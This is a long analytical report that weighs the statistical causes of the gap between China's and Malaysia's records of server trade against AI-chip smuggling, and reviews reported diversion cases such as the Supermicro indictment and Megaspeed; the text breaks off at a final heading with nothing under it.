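Customs services can record the same shipment differently even if nobody lies. They may assign it different values, years, product codes or countries, and one of them may leave it out entirely. UN Comtrade's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019), written for statisticians who reconcile such records, gives three main causes. Exporting and importing countries use different rules to identify a shipment's trading partner, import values include freight and insurance, and some countries leave out goods in bonded warehouses and free zones. The guidelines list shipping time among the lesser causes.

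Both countries have published their rules for recording trade. Malaysia's are in the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Explanatory Notes*, which date from about 2013, and China's are in China Customs' *China Practice on IMTS* (2008). Some details may have changed since, but the main principles probably have not, because both sets of rules are based on the UN's manual for trade statistics.

### Freight, timing and coverage

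The usual 10% allowance for freight and insurance explains only $0.06 billion of the gap when applied to Malaysia's exports. A more generous calculation would subtract these costs from China's entire import figure. If they added 10% to the price of every server, the servers themselves cost $3.41 billion, and the gap would shrink by $0.34 billion.

But freight and insurance add far less than 10% to the price of AI servers, which are very valuable for their weight. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and might cost $300,000. Even at $10 per kilogram, flying it to China would cost $1,300, or less than half a percent of its price. If freight and insurance came to 1%, removing them from China's figure would reduce the gap by about $40 million.

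Delays matter only at the two ends of the period. China counts imports on the day customs releases them, so servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 and cleared Chinese customs in January 2024 would appear only in China's total. Those that left in December 2025 and cleared in January 2026 would appear only in Malaysia's. China's recorded imports averaged about $156 million a month, so even a month-long delay at the start, with nothing to offset it at the end, would explain only 5% of the gap. If the trade was growing, as Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia were, more servers would have been in transit at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2024, and delays would have made the gap slightly smaller.

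Malaysia can take ten months after a year ends to finalise its figures, so the 2025 figures may still have been provisional when Juniewicz published the comparison in September 2026. To close the gap, a revision would have to multiply Malaysia's two-year total by six, which is very unlikely.

Malaysia and China both use the general trade system, which China Customs adopted in 1995, so different treatment of warehouses and free zones is not the cause either. This system counts goods when they cross the national border, even if they go straight into a bonded warehouse. The alternative, the special trade system, leaves out goods that have not cleared customs for domestic use.

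The two countries count leased goods differently. China leaves out goods leased for less than a year, while Malaysia leaves out goods under operational leases, in which the owner rents out equipment rather than selling it in instalments. If a Malaysian company shipped a server to a Chinese customer on a two-year rental, only China would count it. Such rentals could hardly add up to billions of dollars, since the company could instead keep the server in Malaysia and rent out its computing power over the internet.

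Even with the most generous allowances for freight and timing, about $2.65 billion of the gap remains.

### Product codes

Malaysia and China use the same international product codes up to the sixth digit, but an exporter might classify a server under 847150 and the importer might classify the same server under 847180. If this happened often, an analyst who counted only the importers' code would see a large gap even though both countries had recorded every server.

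Differences in how the two countries classify servers could, in principle, explain the entire $3.15 billion. Anyone can check by comparing their totals for all computers and computer parts, under headings 8471 and 8473. Both totals would include servers that the countries recorded under different codes within these headings, so any remaining gap would need another cause.

If a gap disappeared in the wider total, it would be harder to interpret, because smugglers who declare servers as "parts" create the same pattern as exporters who do so by mistake. The wider total would also miss servers declared under less closely related codes, such as those for electrical components.

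The codes also cover both AI servers and ordinary computers, which does not cause a gap but makes it harder to tell what the gap consists of. Price per kilogram can help distinguish them, because China Customs collects two measures of quantity for each product, usually including net weight. A $300,000 AI server costs about $2,300 per kilogram, while an ordinary server might cost a few hundred dollars per kilogram. If the servers in China's record averaged $400 per kilogram, AI servers could make up only a small part of them, whereas an average near $2,000 would mean that AI servers made up most of the value.

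Expensive servers could still have been lawful if they held H20s and arrived before April 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, servers containing about a sixth of the H20s China bought would be worth enough to fill the gap. If H20s were the main explanation, China's recorded server imports from Malaysia should have fallen sharply after April 2025. But H20s would not explain why Malaysia did not record the servers as exports to China.

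### Where a server was made and where it was going

Exporting and importing countries also record different information about a shipment. SESRIC's *IMTS Concepts and Definitions* (2017), a training presentation from a research centre for Islamic countries, summarises the UN manual's recommendations. The exporting country should record the last known destination, while the importing country should record the country of origin, where the goods were made. The importing country should also record the country of consignment, which is the country that sent the goods, provided that nobody bought or sold them or otherwise changed their legal status in another country along the way.

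The United Nations Statistics Division's *Partner Country* (2010) illustrates the three terms with a chain of three countries. For the AI chips, Taiwan could be the country of origin, Malaysia the country of consignment and China the last known destination. Malaysia would then record an export to China, but China would record an import from Taiwan.

China follows this rule in its standard figures, according to both China Customs and UN Comtrade, so the $3.75 billion should consist of servers that importers declared as made in Malaysia. This complicates Epoch's finding, because the simplest smuggling route should not show up in that figure. If a Malaysian company buys a Taiwanese AI server and secretly sends it to China, and the importer correctly declares where it was made, China records an import from Taiwan.

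The table shows how the two countries would record a single $300,000 server, ignoring freight.

| What happens to the server | Malaysia's exports to China | China's imports from Malaysia | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian distributor imports it from Taiwan and openly re-exports it to China | $300,000 | $0 | −$300,000 |
| It flies from Taiwan to China and changes planes in Malaysia | $0 | $0 | None |
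| It changes planes in Malaysia, and the importer wrongly gives Malaysia as its origin | $0 | $300,000 | +$300,000 |
| A factory in Malaysia builds it and ships it directly to China | $300,000 | $300,000 | None |
| A factory in Malaysia builds it and sells it to a Hong Kong distributor, who later sells it to a buyer in mainland China | $0 | $300,000 | +$300,000 |

OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) describes re-exports as the largest source of distortion in statistics on trade in goods. But open re-exports of Taiwanese servers narrow the gap between China's and Malaysia's records, because they add to Malaysia's figure and not to China's. If Malaysia's $0.6 billion includes some of them, then more than $3.15 billion of China's recorded imports has no counterpart in Malaysia's record.

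Two explanations based on country of origin remain. Factories in Malaysia may have built servers that reached China through other places, or importers may have declared servers made elsewhere as Malaysian.

### Malaysian-made servers sold through Singapore or Hong Kong

Malaysia does make servers. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites reports in Taiwan's Economic Daily News about two plants in Johor. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks (cabinets that hold several servers) there in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. At the end of 2024, Supermicro began shipping from new capacity that can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

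Factories in Johor are close to Singapore, where exporters can use a major port and airport. Malaysia tries to record the country where it expects buyers to use the goods, but if the exporter doesn't know the final destination, the Department of Statistics Malaysia counts goods sent through Singapore as exports to Singapore. If a distributor in Singapore then sells a Malaysian-made server to a company in Shanghai, China should count it as an import from Malaysia. The server's whole value then appears in the gap between the two countries' records, even though everyone has followed the rules.

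The factories could easily have produced enough racks to account for the gap. If a rack costs $500,000 on average, the entire gap amounts to 6,300 racks, which Supermicro could produce in less than six weeks at full capacity. Supermicro's plant had only just begun shipping in 2024, so it can account for little of any gap that year, but Wiwynn's plant was already running.

It is less clear why China, itself a major producer of ordinary servers, would have imported $3 billion worth of them through distributors in Singapore or Hong Kong. China had an obvious reason to import AI servers, but most of the advanced ones needed a US licence. H20 servers were an exception until April 2025. If H20 servers from Johor explain most of the gap, Wiwynn probably built most of them, because Supermicro's plant had only about four months before the rules changed.

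Even if Malaysian-made servers explain the gap, they could still have been smuggled. If a Johor factory built a server with eight H200s and a distributor sent it to China through Hong Kong without a licence, that would be smuggling, even if the exporter honestly told Malaysian customs that the buyer was in Hong Kong. This route is realistic, since C4ADS found restricted chips travelling through Southeast Asia to both Hong Kong and the mainland.

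### Other servers that importers declared as Malaysian

Importers may also have named Malaysia as the origin of servers built in Taiwan or elsewhere. A Chinese company that buys a server from a dealer in Kuala Lumpur receives an invoice and shipping papers from Malaysia. Since China charges no tariff on computers, the company normally has little to gain from checking where the server was built, and could easily write "Malaysia" on the customs form by mistake.

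Fisman and Wei found that Chinese customs made this kind of mistake in the 1990s with goods that had only passed through Hong Kong, but its practice may have improved. According to UN Comtrade, 8% of China's imports in 2008 were goods originally from China itself, mostly because of trade through Hong Kong. Chinese customs correctly recorded their origin as China, so it can identify the origin of goods that arrive from somewhere else, at least when the goods are Chinese.

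Mistakes about the origin of servers cannot explain the gap by themselves, because the same servers would also have to be missing from Malaysia's record of exports to China. If a dealer in Malaysia had openly exported them to China, they would be in both records and cancel out. To explain the entire gap, importers would also have to have gotten the origin wrong for at least 84% of the $3.75 billion, and no published estimate shows how often they make this mistake.

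The same is true if the $3.75 billion is based on the country of consignment, which China also records. Taiwanese servers that a Malaysian dealer bought and resold would correctly count as imports from Malaysia. But Malaysia should have counted them as exports to China, so their absence from its export records would still need explaining.

### Servers in transit

Malaysia lawfully leaves some servers out of its export figures. The Department of Statistics Malaysia excludes transit and transshipment cargo that stays under official control while in the country. In one of the department's examples, a shipment from India passes through the Port Klang Free Zone on its way to Spain, and Malaysia counts it as neither an import nor an export.

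Malaysia normally counts goods that enter or leave its free zones, as SESRIC's *Trade Statistics* also explains. If a company imports a server into a free zone, stores it for a month and then sells it to China, the server should appear in Malaysia's exports, unlike one that enters the zone only to be loaded onto the next flight. Statisticians rely on the shipper's description of the stop in Malaysia to tell the two cases apart.

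The servers that Malaysian customs seized in June and October 2026 were in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to Fortune. The June servers were falsely described as "computer components". That description would have affected the permit check, but if customs had let the servers through as transshipment cargo, they would not have appeared in Malaysia's export figures under any description.

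But a server that is only transferred between planes in Malaysia should not appear in China's imports from Malaysia either. Its country of origin is Taiwan, and so is its country of consignment, because nobody bought or sold it on the way. Transit can contribute to the gap only if the Chinese record is wrong about where the server came from, or if someone in Malaysia resold it in transit and China recorded it by consignment.

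An honest mistake seems less likely for a server in transit than for one from a Malaysian dealer's warehouse, since a single set of shipping papers would normally show that the journey began in Taiwan. A mistake becomes more likely if someone issues new papers in Malaysia. Traders sometimes do this for lawful reasons, such as hiding their supplier's identity from a customer. Smugglers have a stronger reason, because new papers also hide the link between the server a manufacturer sold to a Malaysian customer and the one that arrived in China.

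Someone who sends restricted servers through the airport without the necessary licence breaks US rules, even if Malaysian statisticians correctly leave the servers out of the country's export figures. Malaysia's own permit requirement also covers transit and transshipment.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

*Bilateral trade asymmetries*, a study of 210 trading relationships among 15 Asia-Pacific economies, cites a 1996 rule of thumb that discrepancies of up to 20% between two countries' records are acceptable. The sixfold discrepancy for servers is far larger. However, the study covered countries' total trade, in which many errors cancel out. Gaps for individual products can be much larger, as the figures for toys showed.

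Better comparisons would use the same countries in earlier years, other electronics from Malaysia, and servers from other countries in the region. The table shows the pattern expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Malaysian servers before 2023 | Other Malaysian electronics in 2024–25 | Servers from Thailand, Vietnam or Singapore in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-made servers reached China through Singapore or Hong Kong | Little trade, because the Johor plants had yet to open | Similar gaps for goods that use the same routes | Gaps only where factories make servers and sell them through other countries |
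| Importers named the wrong origin for servers that passed through Malaysia | A gap of similar proportions | Gaps for other goods that pass through Malaysia | Gaps too, especially for Singapore, a major transit hub |
| The two countries used different product codes | A gap of similar proportions, unless coding changed | Gaps only for products that are hard to classify | Gaps where exporters use the same codes as in Malaysia |
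| Smugglers sent restricted AI servers | Little or no gap | Little or no gap | Gaps on routes that smugglers use |

If the gap was already sixfold in 2021, that would be strong evidence for an ordinary cause, because the US controls on these chips had not yet begun. Smugglers also had few Taiwanese servers to divert then, since Taiwan was still sending Malaysia very few computers in March 2023.

If the gap opened only in 2023 or 2024, a long-standing difference in coding or record-keeping would be unlikely to explain it. But the timing would not distinguish smuggling from lawful sales by the Johor factories, because both would have grown at about the same time. Trade records for other electronics would be more useful. If Malaysian-made disk drives or network equipment also reached China through Singapore, their records should show large gaps too, even though nobody had reason to smuggle ordinary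 disk drives. If those gaps were absent, routing through Singapore would be a less convincing explanation for the gap in servers.

The results for neighbouring countries would be harder to interpret. A large gap for Vietnam could mean that Chinese importers often get the origin of servers wrong, but it could also reflect smuggling, since C4ADS found restricted chips going through Vietnam. A small gap for Singapore would be more informative, because such a busy hub would probably show a gap if importers routinely named the last stop as the country of origin.

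Taiwan's records could help measure transit. If a Taiwanese exporter declares Malaysia as a server's destination, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but Malaysia records no import if the server only passes through as transshipment cargo. A large shortfall in Malaysia's recorded computer imports from Taiwan would suggest that many servers never entered the Malaysian market, much as European goods declared for Kazakhstan never arrived there.

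The Johor factory explanation is the easiest to test. It can account for the whole gap only if at least $3.15 billion of the servers that Malaysia recorded as exports to places such as Singapore and Hong Kong ended up in mainland China. Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by origin and destination, so its figures should show how many Malaysian servers it sent to the mainland. If Malaysia's server exports to these places were too small, most of the missing servers either never passed through Malaysia or left it in transit, under another product code, with a false destination or without a declaration.

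## Known and alleged cases of AI servers reaching China through Southeast Asia

Court cases, company records and press investigations sometimes show who sent a particular server to China or which chips it held, which customs totals do not. Several describe AI servers that travelled through Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. The largest case involves $2.5 billion of servers, but they probably went through Thailand. The cases that involve Malaysia are either much smaller or less well established.

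### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled these servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

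Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the only dollar amount they expressly say went to China is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, they also say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. If that is right, the true figure is much higher than $510 million. Epoch's April study therefore assumes that the scheme diverted between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers.

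Company-1 allegedly diverted $510 million worth of hardware in about three weeks, almost four times the average monthly gap of about $131 million between China's and Malaysia's records. A few schemes of this size could account for a $3 billion gap.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance staff paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024, after sales to it had reached nearly $100 million in one quarter. They paused shipments again in April 2025, soon lifted the hold, and ordered another review that summer. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the defendants allegedly got past these checks. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1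 had enough data-centre space. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. Shipments stopped only after the Commerce Department asked for a hold in the late summer of 2025.

These deceptions targeted Supermicro and the US government. The unmarked boxes might have misled customs officers too, but the Justice Department does not say how anyone declared the servers when they left Southeast Asia or arrived in China. The case therefore does not confirm that exporters hide servers while importers declare them, which is the pattern that would explain Epoch's finding.

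Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea is stronger evidence of the scheme than an indictment, but it does not establish how much reached China or whether the other two defendants are guilty. Liaw still denied the charges in October (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, but by May he too had pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the three men deceived the company, which has cut ties with them.

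### Company-1 and Thailand

Prosecutors give Company-1's location only as "Southeast Asia". Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and import records are consistent with this. OBON's imports under the trade code that covers AI servers fell steeply when Supermicro paused shipments in October 2024, then climbed in April and May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to require US permits for AI chip sales to Thailand from 15 May, which may explain why Company-1 was in a hurry that spring.

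The same sources named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. Alibaba denies involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Siam AI, a cloud company that OBON helped create, says it had no part in any smuggling. As of May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused any of these companies.

*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the US case against three people who allegedly used buyers in Thailand as a front. In October 2023, one of them ordered 750 servers, 600 of which were to hold restricted chips, for $170 million. According to the Justice Department, the sale fell through after the chip supplier tried and failed to verify the Thai end user in early 2024. A later order for 500 servers also fell through. As of May 2026, one of the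 accused was in custody, the other two had surrendered, and prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

If Bloomberg's identification is correct, the best-supported case of large-scale smuggling through Southeast Asia went through Thailand. That case makes smuggling through Malaysia more plausible, because the same brokers and buyers could have used Malaysian suppliers, but it is not evidence that they did.

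### Smaller cases that name Malaysia

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying. The government said the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but that it did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination.

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions has two entries that appear to correspond to this case. One is $250 million of hardware for Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, and the other is $140 million for Li Ming, one of the accused. Together they total $390 million, about an eighth of the trade gap, and Epoch lists them as about 15,600 H100s. Both entries come to exactly $25,000 per chip, so Epoch probably estimated the number of chips from the dollar amounts. In April 2026 it still described both as allegations.

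The alleged victims in the Singapore case were the suppliers, so prosecutors could win without showing that any servers reached China. A conviction would show that the buyers hid something from the suppliers about servers bound for Malaysia. That could have been resale to China, or use in Malaysia by a customer that the supplier would have refused.

According to Gerut, prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front for sending Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. They say that 400 A100s reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 separate H200s, which the government wants to confiscate. The 400 A100s would fill only 50 servers, and if the men shipped them as separate chips,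 they would not appear in trade figures for servers.

The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025 were also small, totaling $13.4 million. C4ADS does not say how much of this went through Malaysia. The findings come from a nonprofit's investigation, not a court, and C4ADS says that restricted chips "likely" reach Chinese users by these routes.

C4ADS counted only chips that documents and trade data mentioned explicitly. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the exporters in its sample mostly declared their goods truthfully. If they also declared the right destination, their shipments would add nothing to a gap like Epoch's.

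C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Companies without credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts. The purchases appear in Chinese government records, so at least some buyers saw no need to hide them from their own authorities. The records do not show how the chips entered China.

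### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out AI computing power and has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in 2023, according to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Alice Huang ran it for much of 2023, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. By then it had become Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips.

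Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 processors, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites located servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 processors. Epoch AI, which quotes these figures, treats the other 50,000 or so as possibly diverted and values them at about $1.7 billion. Epoch describes the shortfall as being in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres. It could explain more than half the trade gap, a larger share than any other case could.

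A processor that Nvidia did not find has not necessarily gone to China. It might have been at a site the inspectors did not visit, arrived after they left, or still been in a box. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that computers often sit in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. But he also said that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and seemed unwilling to let Nvidia check every box, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A company with nothing to hide would usually want its supplier to count everything, but it might refuse for commercial reasons, such as a customer's demand for secrecy.

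Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI sets the low end of its estimates at zero diverted chips for Megaspeed and at half of the $2.5 billion for the Supermicro scheme.

Renting out servers could explain why Megaspeed bought so much hardware. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Alibaba is known to rent chips abroad. But rented servers stay in their data centres, so renting would not explain why Nvidia could not find so many of Megaspeed's servers.

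US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), they asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list the next month, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. Megaspeed may still have received Nvidia hardware after that. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) describes shipping records, reviewed by Reuters, that show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. The subsidiary's suppliers included a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte.

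On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Three of the seven are in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand. Officials will review their licence applications with a presumption of denial. The department cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. The listing shows that at least four US departments took that risk seriously, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place.

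Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws. On 12 November it announced that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its processors and check its compliance with export controls. A complete and credible inventory would settle whether the 50,000 are missing. Investigations continue in the United States and Singapore.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysian officials have been cautious and not entirely consistent about Megaspeed. Teoh reports that on 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry denied that it had cleared either Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry described the visits as routine monitoring.

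Asked the same day about Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said, "There has not been any indication of that," and added that Malaysia would cooperate if Singapore or the United States made a formal request. Neither had done so. Singapore complained that US authorities gave it only limited information or help when it investigated several companies, including Megaspeed, in 2025.

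Nobody seems to have looked very hard, so the absence of any indication is weak evidence that the servers stayed in Malaysia. More usefully, the ministry said on 13 November that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left, and whether they had left lawfully. Customs officers could compare what Speedmatrix imported with what it or its customers exported, which nobody can do with published totals. Even this check would miss servers exported under a false description or in another company's name. A physical count at the data centres would be more reliable.

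These statements all came before the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and before Gigabyte traced one of its servers from a Malaysian customer to Shanghai.

### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence. The evidence comes from loan documents. One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, offered hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The lender's filings included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips.

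The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with GB200 chips, another Blackwell product, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a lender owned by a local government agency. The server was therefore apparently in China before Epoch's two-year period ended. The filings about the GB300 rack date from November 2026, so the rack could have arrived in either year.

Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to Gigabyte. On 30 November, Gigabyte spokesperson Vincent Liu said the company had matched the number to a server it shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. According to TechSpot, Gigabyte does not know how the machine got to China. It did not name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was one of its customers. It also believed it had later made smaller shipments to the same buyer.

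This is the clearest public link between Malaysia and a restricted AI server in China. A serial number identifies the machine, and the seller confirmed where it had sent it. How the machine then reached China is unknown. It could have gone through several owners or another country, and no published customs record shows how it was declared when it left Malaysia or arrived in China.

Shuoyao says its ties with Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", as Stan reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). Gigabyte says it requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and that it would stop shipments immediately if the Malaysian buyer had broken its agreement. By the end of November, neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company.

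The site may hold much more hardware than these two loans indicate. Days before the Bloomberg report, Reuters found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to secure financing. Much of it was registered at the same data centre. If all of it were restricted hardware from Malaysia, it would account for about 9% of the trade gap, but the records do not show that it was.

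The loan documents also offer some evidence that owners of restricted servers were willing to put them on record, which bears on whether Chinese importers would have declared smuggled servers honestly. Shuoyao gave a bank the details of a restricted rack, and the bank passed them to regulators. Borrowers apparently did not expect trouble from the Chinese authorities. Declaring a server to customs is different, however, because tax is due.

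### Nvidia's changing account

An Nvidia GB300 rack is now in Shanghai, although Nvidia long maintained that smugglers were not getting its most advanced chips into China. Jensen Huang once said that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle, which was plausible because a GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

By May 2026, Nvidia was putting more emphasis on the drawbacks of smuggling, telling Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because the company does not service or support smuggled systems. It also said its own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. After the Shanghai report in November, Nvidia said all its transactions had followed the laws in force at the time, according to 中财网's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

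Jensen Huang dropped his denial at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, saying he now believed, regretfully, that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had never knowingly diverted chips. He told the senators that the smuggling happened further down a long supply chain, at the level of "our customers' customers' customer". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, had opened by accusing him of repeatedly lying about the issue, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

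Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating the company and its affiliates. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) adds that he had known since 2024 of a US government investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia had therefore been worried enough to stop selling to a major customer in June 2025, about a year and a half before Huang publicly acknowledged that smuggling occurred.

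The admission is more credible than the earlier denials because it went against Nvidia's interests. But it gives little indication of the scale of smuggling, and it may not be independent of the other evidence. Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates through media reports, like everyone else. If his belief in smuggling rests largely on the same reports and prosecutions, it should not count as further evidence for them.

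### How the cases relate to the trade gap

The table separates the cases by route and by how well the public evidence places the hardware in China.

| Case | Malaysia on the route? | Amount | Evidence that it reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and Company-1 | No, Thailand according to Bloomberg's sources | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | An indictment and one guilty plea |
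| Failed orders in 2023 and 2024 | No, Thailand | $170 million for the first order | None, since the sales fell through |
| Singapore fraud case | Yes | About $390 million | Not established |
| Florida case | Yes, with Thailand | 400 A100s | Prosecutors' allegations |
| C4ADS shipments | For an unknown share | $13.4 million in total | Shipment records |
| Megaspeed | Yes, for at least part of its hardware | About $1.7 billion not located | No public proof |
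| Gigabyte rack in Shanghai | Yes | One rack | A serial number that the seller confirmed |

In the Malaysian cases, the evidence is weaker where the amounts are larger. The Gigabyte rack is well documented but is a single machine, while Megaspeed's 50,000 processors could explain half the gap but may not have gone to China. The Thai case is the only one in which prosecutors have both a very large amount and a defendant who has admitted taking part.

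China's standard import statistics classify goods by where they were made, so even proven smuggling through Malaysia would not necessarily appear in Epoch's figures. The Gigabyte rack, for example, could add to the gap only if Gigabyte built it in Malaysia or the importer declared it as Malaysian-made.

The Supermicro servers should mostly be absent from the Malaysian figures, since many of them came from the United States. But Supermicro began shipping from its Johor plant at the end of 2024. If it sold some Johor-built servers to Company-1, and these were sent from Thailand to China, Malaysia would have recorded exports to Thailand while China recorded imports from Malaysia. This would have widened the gap even if no smuggler operated in Malaysia. Prosecutors have not alleged this, but Supermicro's sales records would show where it built each server.

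Monthly trade data may contain a trace of the US-built Supermicro servers. If importers declared them correctly, China should have recorded an unusual rise in server imports from the United States around May 2025, and the United States should have recorded no matching exports to China. A rise of several hundred million dollars would show that smuggled servers appear in Chinese import statistics, as the smuggling explanation of the Malaysian gap assumes. If there was no such rise, importers either hid the servers or declared another country of origin.

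## How many chips the gap could represent

The trade gap is measured in dollars, while most estimates of AI chip smuggling count chips. Converting the $3.15 billion gap into chips requires assuming a price per chip, and plausible prices differ by more than a factor of two. The conversion also assumes that the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers, so it shows only how large the smuggling could be.

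### From dollars to chips

The gap is reported as equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, which implies a rather low price of $21,000 each. At $25,000 each, the price in Epoch AI's entries for the Singapore fraud case, the gap represents 126,000 H100s.

Both conversions treat the whole $3.15 billion gap as payment for chips. But if a server with eight H100s costs $300,000 and the chips cost $25,000 each, the chips account for only $200,000 of the server's price. The gap would then equal the price of 10,500 servers containing 84,000 H100s. Dividing the gap by the price of a bare chip overstates that number of chips by 50%.

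Newer chips cost more than older ones but also have more computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. That works out to $31,250 per chip, and at that average the gap would represent about 101,000 chips. The 80,000 chips would have the computing capacity of 141,000 H100s, so at the same ratio the 101,000 chips would equal about 178,000 H100s.

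| Basis for the price | Price per chip | Chips in the gap | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported conversion | $21,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| H100s in the Singapore cases | $25,000 | 126,000 | 126,000 |
| Supermicro case, half B200s | $31,250 | 101,000 | 178,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips, mostly B200s | $34,000 | 93,000 | 206,000 |
| Complete H100 server at $300,000 | $37,500 | 84,000 | 84,000 |
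| Grey-market sales in China, mid-2025 | $42,000 | 76,000 | 139,000 |
| Grey-market order for H100s, 2024 | $50,000 | 63,000 | 63,000 |

The last row comes from a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Fist (2025) describe the order in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the CNAS study that counted online listings for restricted chips. The servers reportedly went from a rented data centre in Malaysia to a buyer in eastern China.

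### The value that importers declared

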